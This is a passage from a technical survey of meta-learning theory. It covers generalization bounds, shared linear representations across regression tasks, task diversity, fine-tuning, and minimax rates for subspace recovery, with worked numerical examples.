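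Jose and Simeone bound the average gap by treating its two sources separately. Let $U$ be whatever the meta-learner passes on to new tasks, and $W$ the model that it fits to one task. For losses between 0 and 1, the average gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{I(U;S_1,\dots,S_T)}{2T}}+\mathbb E_{P\sim Q}\sqrt{\frac{I(W;S\,|\,P)}{2n}}$$

if the algorithm fits and scores each task's model on the same examples. With held-back examples, as in Section 1, the second term disappears. For a choice among a million representations with 3,550 training tasks, the first term is at most 0.044. Baxter's theorem gives 1.17 in the same case, but it holds with high probability, while the information bound limits only the average over possible training sets.

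This kind of bound is useless when the mutual information is infinite, which can happen when a deterministic algorithm returns real-valued weights. *Evaluated CMI Bounds for Meta Learning* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022) avoids this by using information about coin tosses instead. It supposes that twice as many tasks are drawn as necessary, with twice as many examples for each, and that fair coin tosses decide which task and which example of each pair go into the training data. The bound depends on how much information the algorithm's losses give about the tosses, which is always finite because each toss carries at most $\ln2$ units of information. If the losses on training examples look just like those on the others, they give no information about the tosses, and the gap is zero on average.

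Hellström and Durisi also criticise earlier papers for ignoring how the information changes with the sample size, which makes the stated rates hard to compare. They work out this dependence for shared representations and obtain $\sqrt{C(\mathcal H)/(nT)+C(\mathcal G)/n}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $C(\cdot)$ is the complexity of a class. The two-step bound of Maurer and colleagues has the form $\sqrt{C(\mathcal H)/T}+\sqrt{C(\mathcal G)/n}$.

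Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization*, do without the intermediate step altogether. They compare the training loss directly with the transfer risk, through the information that the data share with $U$ and the task models together. In its simplest form, such a bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{I(U,W_1,\dots,W_T;\,S_1,\dots,S_T)}{2nT}}.$$

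The information in the numerator is at most the information in $U$ plus a separate amount for each task, so the bound divides the shared part by $nT$ and the average task's part by $n$. Wen and colleagues give the rate as $1/\sqrt{nT}$, compared with $1/\sqrt T+1/\sqrt n$ for Jose and Simeone. When the training loss is zero, Wen and colleagues' rate is $1/(nT)$. Other versions of their bound use only a single number, the difference between two losses, which makes the information much easier to estimate. In their experiments, the bounds were close to the measured gap.

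However, the $1/\sqrt{nT}$ rate cannot hold for every meta-distribution. The example with two random signs from the previous section is a counterexample if the two kinds of task are equally common. The algorithm keeps whichever sign matches the label in more of the training tasks. With 100 tasks, this selection makes the training loss about 0.02 lower than the transfer risk, even with unlimited examples per task. There are two representations and four possible heads for each task, so the information is at most $\ln2+100\ln4\approx139$. With 10,000 examples per task, the formula above gives 0.008, which is smaller than the actual gap. Examples from a random task are independent only conditional on the task, but dividing by $nT$ treats them as unconditionally independent. The rate that Hellström and Durisi obtain for representations matches the one in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, which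 assumes task diversity, an assumption this example violates.

### Splitting each task's data

Meta-learning algorithms differ in how they use the $n$ examples of a training task. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) adapts a shared starting point to one part of the examples and scores the result on the rest. Reptile and the learner that Wang and Arora analyse use all the examples for both purposes.

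For example, suppose the labels in each task vary around an unknown mean with variance $s^2$, and the algorithm predicts the average label of its sample under the squared loss. Fitting and scoring on the same 10 examples gives an expected training loss of $0.9s^2$, but the expected loss on a fresh example is $1.1s^2$. Fitting on five examples and scoring on the other five gives $1.2s^2$, which is correct for a learner with five examples but too high for a new task where all 10 are available for fitting.

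In stability bounds, the split removes the term $\beta$, because held-back examples don't influence the model they are used to evaluate. Wang and Arora cite results from 2020 and 2022 showing that the gap is of order $1/\sqrt T$ regardless of the number of examples per task, and that this rate is nearly optimal. The proofs assume that the loss after adaptation is convex or smooth as a function of the starting point. This is a strong assumption, because the loss after a gradient step can be neither convex nor smooth even when the original loss is both.

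The split also affects what an algorithm can learn. Suppose an algorithm uses the old tasks to choose the strength of a ridge penalty, which shrinks the weights of a regression. If it scores models on the same examples used to fit them, it will always choose zero, because the loss on those examples is always lowest with no penalty. Scoring the models on held-back examples can reveal that some shrinkage helps.

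The 2025 bounds by Balcan, Goyal and Sharma, introduced in the previous section, apply to this kind of tuning, with separate validation examples in each task. Leaving out constants, with 1,000 tasks, 100 input dimensions, 200 examples per task and $\delta=0.05$, their bound for well-behaved inputs is about 0.06 and the earlier worst-case bound is about 0.32. Their bound has a term in $1/\sqrt{nT}$ and a separate term in $1/\sqrt T$ that covers the differences between tasks, so it is consistent with the example of the two signs.

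## 2020 to 2021: regression tasks that share a linear representation

Most of the transfer bounds in the previous two sections need many training tasks, because they contain a term of order $1/\sqrt T$ that more data per task cannot reduce. Practitioners often have only a few tasks, with thousands of examples each. In 2020, two research groups proved that this term disappears for regression tasks that share a few linear features, so that all $nT$ training examples help with a new task.

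### The model

Each label is a linear function of the input plus noise:

$$y=\langle x,\beta_t\rangle+z,\qquad \beta_t=B\alpha_t.$$

All tasks share the matrix $B$, which has $d$ rows and $k$ orthonormal columns. Each task $t$ has its own head $\alpha_t$, a list of $k$ numbers. The task vectors $\beta_t$ therefore all lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace, which the learner does not know. For example, each task might be to predict a different hormone level from the same 100 blood measurements, with every level depending on the same five combinations of those measurements.

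Unless stated otherwise, the input coordinates below are uncorrelated with variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and the heads have length 1. Under the squared loss, the excess risk of an estimate $\hat\beta$ is then $\|\hat\beta-\beta\|^2$, and always predicting zero gives an excess risk of 1.

This model became the standard test case because it is simple enough for exact comparisons. Least squares on the new task alone has an excess risk of about $d/m$. A learner who already knew $B$ would fit only $k$ numbers, so its excess risk would be about $k/m$. We can judge a meta-learning theorem by how close its bound comes to $k/m$.

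Learning the representation here means learning the subspace spanned by the columns of $B$, because rotating the columns within that subspace and the heads to match changes no prediction. The error is measured by $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the estimate misses some direction completely. Describing the subspace takes about $dk$ numbers and each head takes $k$, which makes about $k+dk/T$ per task, the same form as Baxter's $a+b/T$ law.

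The model still has the main difficulty of feature learning, because the unknown $B$ is multiplied by unknown heads, which makes the least-squares problem non-convex. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, point out that finding the best fit in such problems is NP-hard in general, and that good guarantees were missing even for this linear case. They calculate that the 2016 theorem of Maurer and colleagues gives a bound of roughly $k\sqrt{d/T}+\sqrt{k/m}$ here. With $d=100$, $k=5$ and 20 tasks, the first term is about 11.

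### Finding the subspace from squared labels

Tripuraneni and colleagues avoid the non-convex problem with the method of moments, which computes averages of products of the data and solves for the unknowns. Their estimator assumes standard Gaussian inputs, and its derivation takes four steps:

1. Suppose first that $\beta$ is the first coordinate direction $e_1$, so that the label is $x_1$ plus noise. Consider the matrix $x_1^2\,xx^\top$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $x_1^2x_ix_j$. Its expected value is 0 off the diagonal. On the diagonal it is $\mathbb E[x_1^4]=3$ in the first position and 1 everywhere else. The expected matrix is therefore $I+2e_1e_1^\top$.
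2. A standard Gaussian distribution looks the same from every direction. For any $\beta$, the expected value of $\langle x,\beta\rangle^2xx^\top$ is thus $\|\beta\|^2I+2\beta\beta^\top$. The noise adds another $I$, and the cross terms vanish because the noise has mean zero.
3. Averaging over all the training examples gives
$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac1{nT}\sum_{t,i}y_{ti}^2\,x_{ti}x_{ti}^\top\Big]=(1+\operatorname{tr}\Gamma)\,I+2\Gamma,\qquad \Gamma=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\beta_t\beta_t^\top.$$
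4. Adding a multiple of the identity raises all eigenvalues equally and leaves the eigenvectors alone. If the task vectors span the whole subspace, the top $k$ eigenvectors of this matrix span it too.

The algorithm computes the average on the left from the data and returns its top $k$ eigenvectors. With five features and heads spread evenly over all directions, the expected matrix has eigenvalue 2.4 inside the subspace and 2 outside it.

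The squares are essential because the simpler average of $yx$ has expected value $\beta_t$ for task $t$, so the contributions of two tasks with opposite vectors would cancel. In the squared version, both contribute the same $\beta\beta^\top$.

The real average differs from its expected value by a random matrix. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that its size, measured by its largest singular value, is about $\sqrt{d/(nT)}$, up to logarithmic factors. A classical result, the Davis–Kahan theorem, limits how far such a disturbance can turn the top eigenvectors: by no more than the size of the disturbance divided by the gap between the eigenvalues, up to a constant. Half of that gap is $\nu$, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\alpha_t\alpha_t^\top$ over the training tasks. For heads of length 1 it is at most $1/k$, with equality when they spread evenly. This gives

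$$\sin^2\theta\lesssim\frac{d}{\nu^2nT}\approx\frac{dk^2}{nT}.$$

The bound depends on the total number of examples, not the number per task, and the algorithm does not need to know which task each example came from. If the heads are equally well spread, 20,000 tasks with five examples each give the same bound as 20 tasks with 5,000 each. In the first case, no training task could be solved on its own, because five examples cannot determine a vector with 100 coordinates.

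The estimator depends on the shape of the input distribution. Suppose each input coordinate is a random sign instead of a Gaussian variable, and every task vector is $\pm e_1$. Then $x_1^2$ is always 1, so the expected matrix is a multiple of the identity and the estimator cannot identify the direction $e_1$.

Most practitioners would use gradient descent on the squared error instead. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that this is reasonable when the loss includes a term that keeps the two factors balanced. Within a bounded region, every local minimum then gives a subspace close to the true one, with a squared subspace error of about $\max(T,d)\,k^2/(nT)$ for well-spread heads. This matches the moment estimator when there are at most $d$ tasks. With more than $d$ tasks, the bound is about $k^2/n$, and adding tasks does not reduce it.

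### The error on a new task

For a new task, the learner maps its $m$ inputs to the $k$ estimated features and fits the head by ordinary least squares. Two errors remain. The part of the new $\beta$ that lies outside the estimated subspace is out of reach, and its squared length is at most $\sin^2\theta$. Inside the subspace, fitting $k$ numbers costs about $k/m$. For well-spread training heads and any new head of bounded length, Tripuraneni and colleagues obtain an excess risk of order

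$$\frac{dk^2}{nT}+\frac km,$$

again up to logarithmic factors.

With $d=100$, $k=5$, 20 training tasks of 5,000 examples each, and 50 examples of the new task, the bound is $0.025+0.1$ if constants are dropped. The corresponding figure for learning the new task alone is $d/m=2$. This is only a rough guide, because with fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many vectors fit the data perfectly. For Gaussian inputs, the shortest such vector has an expected excess risk of about 1.5, which is still worse than always predicting zero. If the learner knew the subspace, the expected excess risk would be 0.11.

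The first term, $dk^2/(nT)$, does not shrink as $m$ grows, so transfer can do harm. Learning the new task alone gives $d/m$, which falls below the first term once $m$ exceeds $nT/k^2$, or 4,000 examples here. Tripuraneni and colleagues connect this to the negative transfer observed in large neural networks.

Their simulations show both outcomes, and all use 100 input dimensions and five features. In the first, each training task had only five examples, but the new task had 2,500. As the number of tasks grew, the moment estimator's subspace slowly improved, while gradient descent did poorly. Both were much worse on the new task than plain regression that ignored the old tasks. The formulas predict this, since regression alone has an excess risk of about 0.04, and reducing the subspace error to that level would take about 12,500 tasks.

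In the second simulation, each training task and the new task had 25 examples. Both methods learned useful features and beat regression fitted only to the new task's data. The third simulation used 20 training tasks and 50 examples of the new task. The error fell substantially as the number of examples per training task grew, which a bound that depends only on $T$ cannot explain.

Gradient descent needed far fewer examples than the moment estimator in the last two simulations, although the moment estimator has the better guarantee. One reason is that the average of $y^2xx^\top$ varies with the sampled inputs even when the labels have no noise, whereas a least-squares fit can then be exact.

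### Least squares with different inputs for each task

The second group studied the least-squares fit itself, assuming that the learner can find the best one. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, allow the input distribution to differ from task to task, and it need not be Gaussian. Their theorem for linear features needs the following conditions:

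- **Tails.** After rescaling to unit variance in every direction, the inputs have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian distribution.
- **Coverage of the inputs.** In every direction, the variance of each training task's inputs is at least $c$ times that of the new task's inputs.
- **Task diversity.** The training heads have similar lengths and cover all $k$ directions about evenly, so that $\nu$ is at least of order $1/k$.
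- **A typical new task.** The new head comes from a distribution that favours no direction much more than the average.
- **Sample sizes.** There are at least $2k$ training tasks, $n$ is well above $d$, $m$ is well above $k$, and $cn\ge m$.

With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the excess risk averaged over new heads is then, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{dk}{c\,nT}+\frac km\right).$$

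If the training tasks' inputs have a tenth of the variance in some direction that the new task's inputs have, the first term is ten times larger.

The proof starts from a short argument about the training data. Let $E$ be the list of differences between the fitted and the true predictions on all $nT$ training inputs, and let $Z$ be the list of noise values. The fit is at least as close to the noisy labels as the truth is, and rearranging that inequality gives $\|E\|^2\le2\langle Z,E\rangle$. The length of $E$ is therefore at most twice the largest inner product between the noise and any list of length 1 that two shared-feature models could differ by. Such lists have on the order of $dk+kT$ free parameters, so $\|E\|^2$ is about $\sigma^2(dk+kT)$. Per example, this is

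$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{dk}{nT}+\frac kn\right).$$

Since each task has more examples than input dimensions, a small error on the training inputs implies a small error on fresh inputs from the same tasks. Diversity among the tasks extends this guarantee to a new task. The condition $cn\ge m$ makes the $k/n$ term no larger than $k/m$.

If the new head is fixed and may point in the worst direction, the first term grows to $dk^2/(c\,nT)$ and a term $k^2/(cn)$ appears. The table compares the guarantees for the same numbers as above, with $c=\sigma=1$ and omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

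| Method | Training examples per task | Excess risk on the new task | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the new task alone | none | $d/m$ | 2 |
| Moment estimator, any new head | a few are enough | $dk^2/(nT)+k/m$ | 0.125 |
| Joint least squares, average new head | well above $d$ | $dk/(nT)+k/m$ | 0.105 |
| Joint least squares, any new head | well above $d$ | $dk^2/(nT)+k^2/n+k/m$ | 0.130 |

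How close these rates come to the best possible ones is the subject of the next section.

Du and colleagues extend the result beyond linear features. If all tasks have the same input distribution, the term $dk$ is replaced by a measure of how well the class of representations can fit noise on the training inputs. They give the example of a large collection of photographs, where each task is to decide whether an image belongs to a particular class. The number of features can also be large if the size of the weights is limited. This holds for both linear features and networks with one hidden layer, although the error then falls like $1/\sqrt{nT}$ and $1/\sqrt m$.

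### Task diversity in place of random tasks

The step from training tasks to a new one takes two lines of algebra. Let $M$ be the part of $B$ that lies outside the estimated subspace. The error that the missing part causes on task $t$ is $\|M\alpha_t\|^2$. Its average over the training tasks satisfies

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\|M\alpha_t\|^2\ \ge\ \nu\,\|M\|_F^2,$$

where $\|M\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. For any new head $\alpha$ of length 1, $\|M\alpha\|^2\le\|M\|_F^2$, so the error on the new task is at most $1/\nu$ times the average error on the old ones. With evenly spread training heads this factor is $k$. If the new head is random and equally likely to point in any direction, its expected error is only $\|M\|_F^2/k$, and the factor of $k$ disappears. That is why the bound for an average head is better than the bound for the worst one.

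This argument works without a meta-distribution, because the training tasks can be any fixed collection with well-spread heads. Heads drawn at random from a well-spread distribution meet this diversity condition with high probability once there are enough of them.

In the example with two random signs from Section 3, the learner needed many tasks to find out which sign future tasks would use more often. In the linear model, one representation suits every task, so it hardly matters how often each kind of task appears. Five tasks with linearly independent heads determine a five-dimensional subspace, and the remaining uncertainty comes from noise in the examples.

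Du and colleagues note that with i.i.d. tasks and no further condition, an excess risk of order $1/T$ can be unavoidable even when one representation fits every task. For example, suppose there are two shared directions, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and each task uses $b_2$ with probability $1/T$ and $b_1$ otherwise. With probability of about 37%, none of the $T$ training tasks uses $b_2$. The learner then cannot find $b_2$, and its excess risk is close to 1 on the one new task in $T$ that uses it. The average excess risk is therefore at least about $0.37/T$, even with unlimited examples per task. The task diversity assumption rules this case out.

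In the same example, diversity fails if all the training tasks use $b_1$, because then $\nu=0$. The expected matrix in the moment estimator has eigenvalue 4 along $b_1$ and eigenvalue 2 in the 99 other directions, so the second eigenvector is arbitrary. For a new task along $b_2$, the average excess risk is about 0.99, nearly the same as always predicting zero. More data from the same training tasks cannot reduce it.

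If 1% of the training tasks use $b_2$, the data still contain all the information in principle. But $\nu$ is 0.01 instead of the 0.5 of a balanced collection, which makes the bound $d/(\nu^2nT)$ 2,500 times larger. With 100,000 training examples, the bound rises from 0.004 to 10, too large to guarantee anything. If the share of new tasks that need $b_2$ is also 1%, failing to learn it adds about 0.01 to the average error, so the average can be good even when the guarantee for every new task is poor.

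### Other losses and features

The argument with $M$ relies on linear heads and the squared loss. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* defines diversity directly through losses, so that it applies to any heads and features. For a representation $h$, let $\Delta_{\text{train}}(h)$ be the average, over the training tasks, of the extra risk that remains when each task uses its best head on $h$ instead of the true predictor. Let $\Delta_{\text{new}}(h)$ be the largest such extra risk over all the new tasks of interest. The training tasks are $(\nu,\xi)$-diverse if

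$$\Delta_{\text{new}}(h)\le\frac{\Delta_{\text{train}}(h)}{\nu}+\xi\qquad\text{for every }h\in\mathcal H.$$

In words, a representation that works well for the old tasks cannot be bad for a new one. For linear heads and the squared loss, the definition reduces to the condition on the spread of the heads. The resulting bound on the excess risk is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac1\nu\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal H)+T\,C(\mathcal G)}{nT}}+\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal G)}{m}}+\xi,$$

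where $C(\cdot)$ again measures complexity. The bound requires that all tasks have the same input distribution and that the true representation and heads belong to $\mathcal H$ and $\mathcal G$.

The generality has a price, because the bound contains square roots of the quantities that appeared without them in the linear model. For classification by logistic regression on $k$ shared linear features, it becomes

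$$\frac1\nu\left(\sqrt{\frac{dk^2}{nT}}+\sqrt{\frac kn}\right)+\sqrt{\frac km}.$$

In the running example with evenly spread heads, the bound is about 1.3, compared with $\sqrt{d/m}\approx1.4$ for learning each task alone, so it barely shows a benefit. With 100 times as many examples per task, the bound falls to about 0.4.

The same theorem covers deep networks with a linear head for each task, and a model in which all tasks share one direction $b$ and each applies its own increasing function to $\langle b,x\rangle$. For the second model, the paper proves only $\nu\ge1/T$, so the first part of the bound may grow as tasks are added. The set of new tasks also grows, since it contains everything close to a weighted average of the training functions.

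Later work has used the definition to study which collections of tasks are diverse. *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (2021) notes that diversity requires at least $k$ training tasks when all heads are linear, and examines what changes when the new task's head is of a different kind from the training tasks' heads. *Towards Few-Shot Adaptation of Foundation Models via Multitask Finetuning* (2024) applies the idea to large pretrained models finetuned on several tasks. In its analysis, $\nu$ can be arbitrarily small when those tasks miss some of the features the target task uses.

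### What a starting point can pass on

Many popular meta-learners, including MAML and Reptile, learn a starting point for gradient descent. In *A Sample Complexity Separation between Non-Convex and Convex Meta-Learning*, Saunshi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ask whether this can work when tasks share a subspace. They study the smallest case, with $k=1$ and two equally likely tasks whose vectors are $w$ and $-w$, where $w$ has length 1. The inputs are standard Gaussian.

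Suppose first that the model is an ordinary linear regression, so the loss is convex. The meta-learner supplies a starting vector $w_0$, and gradient descent on the new task starts from there, running either for a limited number of steps or to convergence with a penalty on large weights. Saunshi and colleagues prove that, for every $w_0$, reaching an excess risk of $\varepsilon<1/2$ takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples from the new task, even after infinitely many training tasks with unlimited data.

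A short calculation suggests why. The average squared distance from $w_0$ to the two solutions is $\|w_0\|^2+1$, which is smallest at $w_0=0$, a starting point any learner could choose without seeing a task. The tasks share a line, which a single point cannot describe.

Replacing the vector with a product of two layers gives the prediction $\langle v,Ax\rangle$, where $A$ is a $d\times d$ matrix. The model can represent the same functions, but the loss is no longer convex. Reptile visits the training tasks in turn, trains to convergence on each, and moves its starting point a fraction of the way towards the trained parameters. Saunshi and colleagues start it from $A=\kappa I$, with a small $\kappa>0$, and $v=0$. They show that the factor $a$ by which $A$ stretches the direction of $w$ then grows, while the factor in all other directions stays $\kappa$.

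Let $v=bw$. This happens because gradient descent with very small steps on one task keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant and ends where $ab=1$ for the task $w$, or $ab=-1$ for the task $-w$. Starting from $a=0.1$ and $b=0$, it arrives at $a\approx1.002$ and $b\approx\pm0.998$. The sign of the task affects only $b$, so over many tasks the changes in $b$ tend to cancel, while those in $a$ always add up.

For the new task, the learner keeps $A$ fixed and fits only $v$, with a penalty on its size. The penalty favours the stretched direction, which needs smaller weights than any other, so the fit practically reduces to regression on a single feature. About $1/\varepsilon$ examples are enough, which for $d=100$ is a hundredth of the convex requirement, ignoring constants. Training a shared $A$ and one $v$ per task together, again by gradient descent from $\kappa I$, has the same effect.

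The result is a proof of principle under generous conditions, since training uses each task's exact risk instead of samples and requires many tasks, though only polynomially many in $d$. The outcome also depends on the path that training takes, because setting $A=I$ and each $v$ to its own task vector fits every training task perfectly without learning anything about what the tasks share. A layer with only $k$ outputs, as in the models of Du and colleagues, excludes that solution. Saunshi and colleagues left open the analysis of Reptile for subspaces with more than one dimension.

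The lower bound is consistent with the stability results of the previous section, which guarantee a small error when the best models for different tasks are close together. Here those models are a distance of 2 apart.

### Frozen features and fine-tuning

The bounds of Tripuraneni and colleagues and of Du and colleagues concern features that stay frozen while the new task fits its head. Chua, Lei and Lee (2021), in *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning*, object that any error in the features then remains, even with unlimited data from the new task. They also consider it unrealistic that very different tasks should need exactly the same features. In their model, tasks share a representation only approximately:

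$$\beta_t=B\alpha_t+u_t,\qquad \|u_t\|\le r.$$

Their method, a relative of MAML, searches for a representation with the property that every training task has a good representation of its own nearby. On a new task it adjusts both the features and the head by gradient descent. If the inputs have covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and the noise has variance 1, the excess risk is of order

$$\frac km+r\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{m}}$$

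plus an error from the finite training data, and it is never worse than order $d/m$. The second term is the cost of learning the deviation $u$, which is cheap if the deviation is short.

Chua and colleagues then construct a family of tasks on which frozen features fail. With 100 inputs and $k=5$, five inputs are strong (variance 1) and 95 are weak (variance 0.05). Each task vector has a part of length about 3.2 in an unknown five-dimensional subspace of the weak inputs, and a deviation of length 1 among the strong inputs.

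The deviation contributes a variance of 1 to the labels, and the long part only $3.2^2\times0.05\approx0.5$. Least squares with five frozen features therefore selects the five strong inputs, even with unlimited tasks and data. A new task must then learn the long part from its own examples, among 95 weak inputs. Chua and colleagues prove that any method that builds on these features, even one that corrects them afterwards, has a worst-case error of at least order $d/m$, the same as learning alone. Their method learns the long part from the old tasks and the short deviation from the new one, which gives an error of order $1/\sqrt m$. With 400 examples of the new task and constants dropped, these rates give 0.05 for their method and 0.25 for learning alone.

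The guarantee for fine-tuning requires $m$ to be well above $d$, so it does not cover the case of 50 examples in 100 dimensions, where sharing features helps most. Once $m$ exceeds $d^2$, $d/m$ is the smaller of the two errors.

The counterexample also depends on how many features the frozen method may use. The long parts and the deviations together lie in a $2k$-dimensional subspace that all tasks share. With enough training data, a frozen representation with ten features instead of five would recover that subspace, and the new task would only require fitting ten numbers.

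## 2020 to 2026: how many tasks and examples the linear model needs

Counting unknowns gives a first idea of how much data the linear model needs. It takes $k(d-k)$ numbers to describe a $k$-dimensional subspace, a little less than $dk$, and each head adds $k$ more. Every example supplies one equation. Without noise, the training data can therefore determine all the unknowns only if

$$nT\ge k(d-k)+kT.$$

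With $d=100$, $k=5$ and 25 examples per task, 24 tasks are enough by this count. With five examples per task, no number of tasks is enough, because each new task adds as many unknowns as equations.

With noise, the squared error should be about the number of unknowns divided by the number of examples. The subspace has about $dk$ unknowns, so learning it should take on the order of $dk$ examples in total. The guarantee for the moment estimator in the previous section requires about $dk^2$, and much of the work since 2020 has tried to remove the extra factor of $k$. As before, the noise has variance 1, the heads have length 1, and the heads spread evenly over the $k$ directions unless stated otherwise.

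### What no method can beat

A method's worst-case error is its error on the problem where it does worst. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve, so a lower bound on it applies to the worst-case error of every possible method.

Tripuraneni and colleagues prove such a bound for recovering the subspace from Gaussian inputs. With at least about $dk$ examples in total, there are heads for which every method has, for some subspace and with probability at least 1/4, a squared error of order

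$$\sin^2\theta\gtrsim\max\left(\frac{1}{\nu\,nT},\ \frac{dk}{nT}\right),$$

where $\nu$ again measures how strongly the training heads use their weakest direction. The proof turns estimation into identification. The logarithm of the number of clearly different subspaces grows like $k(d-k)$, so picking out the right one takes about that much information. Two subspaces at distance $s$ produce labels that differ by about $s$, and with noise of variance 1 each example then carries only about $s^2$ units of information. The term with $\nu$ comes from two subspaces that differ only in a direction that the heads hardly use.

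With 100,000 training examples, $d=100$ and $k=5$, the limit is 0.005 if we ignore constants. The moment estimator's guarantee is 0.025.

Lucas, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning*, ask how well any method can do on a new task when the tasks need not share a subspace. In their example, each task is to recover a polynomial from noisy points. The polynomials' coefficients vary around an unknown average, most of whose entries are zero. A learner estimates this average from three training tasks, then fits a fourth polynomial to only five points, keeping its coefficients near that average. The result is close to the true curve, whereas an ordinary fit to the same five points is far off.

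Their lower bound for linear regression allows any coefficient vector of length at most 1. If the inputs and the noise have unit scale, the squared error on the new task is at least of order

$$\frac{d}{2^{-d}\,nT+m}.$$

In 10 dimensions, 100,000 old examples count for no more than about 98 new ones in this formula, and in 100 dimensions they count for nothing. This lower bound falls to zero as $nT$ grows, whereas Lucas and colleagues' upper bound for the method in the example levels off. They suspect that the lower bound is too weak when there are many training tasks. Even with unlimited data from every training task, knowing the average coefficients helps about as much as $2\sigma^2/\sigma_\theta^2$ extra examples of the new task, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of the coefficients around their average. Old tasks therefore help little if the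 coefficients vary widely and have nothing in common beyond their average.

### Alternating minimisation

Once we fix either the subspace or the heads, finding the other is ordinary regression. In 2021, Thekumparampil and co-authors analysed a method that uses this fact:

1. Fix the subspace and fit the $k$ numbers of each head to that task's examples.
2. Fix the heads and fit the $dk$ numbers of the matrix $B$ to all the examples.
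3. Make the columns of $B$ orthonormal again, and repeat.

Even and Massoulié (2025), in *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression*, report that such methods need well over $k^2$ examples per task, well over $dk^2$ in total, and a starting subspace partly aligned with the true one. They need more than $k$ examples per task in any case, because if $n\le k$, step 1 fits every task perfectly whatever the subspace is, which leaves no errors for step 2 to correct.

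### Averaging before squaring

The moment estimator squares each label separately and ignores which examples belong to the same task. A better approach is to average within each task first. For standard Gaussian inputs, the vector

$$\hat\beta_t=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_{ti}x_{ti}$$

has expected value $\beta_t$. The top $k$ eigenvectors of the average of $\hat\beta_t\hat\beta_t^\top$ then estimate the subspace. The expected value of this average is

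$$\frac2n\,I+\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\Gamma,\qquad \Gamma=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\beta_t\beta_t^\top.$$

With one example per task ($n=1$), this matrix is the one the moment estimator uses, and for $k=5$ its eigenvalues are 2.4 inside the subspace and 2 outside it. With 25 examples per task, they are about 0.29 and 0.08, so the subspace is much easier to identify.

Niu and co-authors used this kind of refinement in 2024 to reach a squared error of order $dk/(nT)$, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In 2025, Tian and co-authors obtained the same rate with another spectral method (one based on eigenvectors or singular vectors), designed for cases where some tasks do not fit the model. A single such task can displace a true direction. With 20 tasks and five evenly used directions, each direction contributes an eigenvalue of 0.2 to $\Gamma$, and one task whose vector has length 2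 and points outside the subspace also contributes 0.2.

### A gradient method that reaches the limit

Spectral methods rely on special features of the linear model, such as the form of the noise. Minimising the prediction error directly is more general. Even and Massoulié analyse the best fit among all sets of task vectors that have bounded length and lie in a common $k$-dimensional subspace. With well over $k$ examples per task, its average squared error on the training tasks is of order $k(d+T)/(nT)$, up to logarithmic factors. The result extends to other convex losses, such as the logistic loss. However, the best fit is hard to compute.

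Ding, Du and Fang (2026), in *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning...*, give a gradient method that comes with a guarantee. It starts from small random values for $B$ and the heads $W$, and runs plain gradient descent on the squared error until it is near a solution. In a second phase, it adds the penalty

$$\tfrac18\,\|B^\top B-WW^\top\|_F^2,$$

which keeps the two factors balanced. The number of steps grows only logarithmically, and for $T\le d$ the average squared error on the training tasks is of order $dk/(nT)$.

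However, for Gaussian inputs the theorem needs a large sample for each task, about $dk$ examples before constants, or 500 in the running example. With that many examples, each task could be learned alone with an error of about $d/n=0.2$. With 50 tasks, the joint method reduces this to about 0.02, which is useful, but 500 examples per task is far from the few-shot setting.

The guarantee for a new task is also weaker. For the worst-case head, Ding and colleagues obtain $dk^2/(nT)+k/m$, the same rate as in 2020. As in the previous section, the step from old tasks to new ones adds the extra factor of $k$. Bounding the angle $\theta$ directly avoids this factor.

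### The weakest direction sets the rate

Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, bound that angle for heads that may be spread very unevenly. Their minimax rate for linear regression is

$$\sin^2\theta\approx\frac{d}{\nu\,nT}+\frac{d}{\nu^2n^2T}.$$

To see where the two terms come from, suppose we estimate each task vector separately. The error in each coordinate then has variance about $1/n$, and $\nu$ is the average squared signal in the weakest direction. If $\nu$ is larger than $1/n$, the signal exceeds the noise and the term $d/(\nu nT)$ dominates. If $\nu$ is smaller, the signal is visible only after averaging over many tasks, and the other term dominates. For evenly spread heads, $\nu=1/k$, so the dominant term changes at about $k$ examples per task.

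Earlier upper bounds contained an extra factor, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $\Gamma$. Suppose 19 of 20 tasks use one direction and one uses another, with $d=100$ and 5,000 examples per task. The older bound on $\sin^2\theta$ is about 0.38, and the new rate is $d/n = 0.02$. The new rate equals the error of regression on the one unusual task alone, so the other 19 tasks neither improve nor worsen the estimate of the rare direction.

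Cai and colleagues get this rate by correcting a bias. If the inputs are correlated, the least-squares errors are larger in some directions, and the eigenvectors tilt towards those directions. In their two-dimensional example with weak signals, an error correlation of 0.5 tilts the estimate by 22.5 degrees, even with infinitely many tasks. Their method rescales the estimates so that the average error is equal in all directions, computes the subspace, and then reverses the rescaling.

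For a new task with Gaussian inputs, the excess risk is at most of order $\sin^2\theta+k/m$ for any direction of the new head. With 20 tasks of 5,000 examples each, evenly spread heads, $k=5$ and $m=50$, this sum is 0.105, compared with 0.125 for the moment estimator. The matching lower and upper bounds for regression require $n$ to be at least of order $d$. For binary classification with Gaussian inputs, the same rate is optimal once $n$ is of order $k$, provided the number of tasks is not exponentially large in $n$.

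### One example per task

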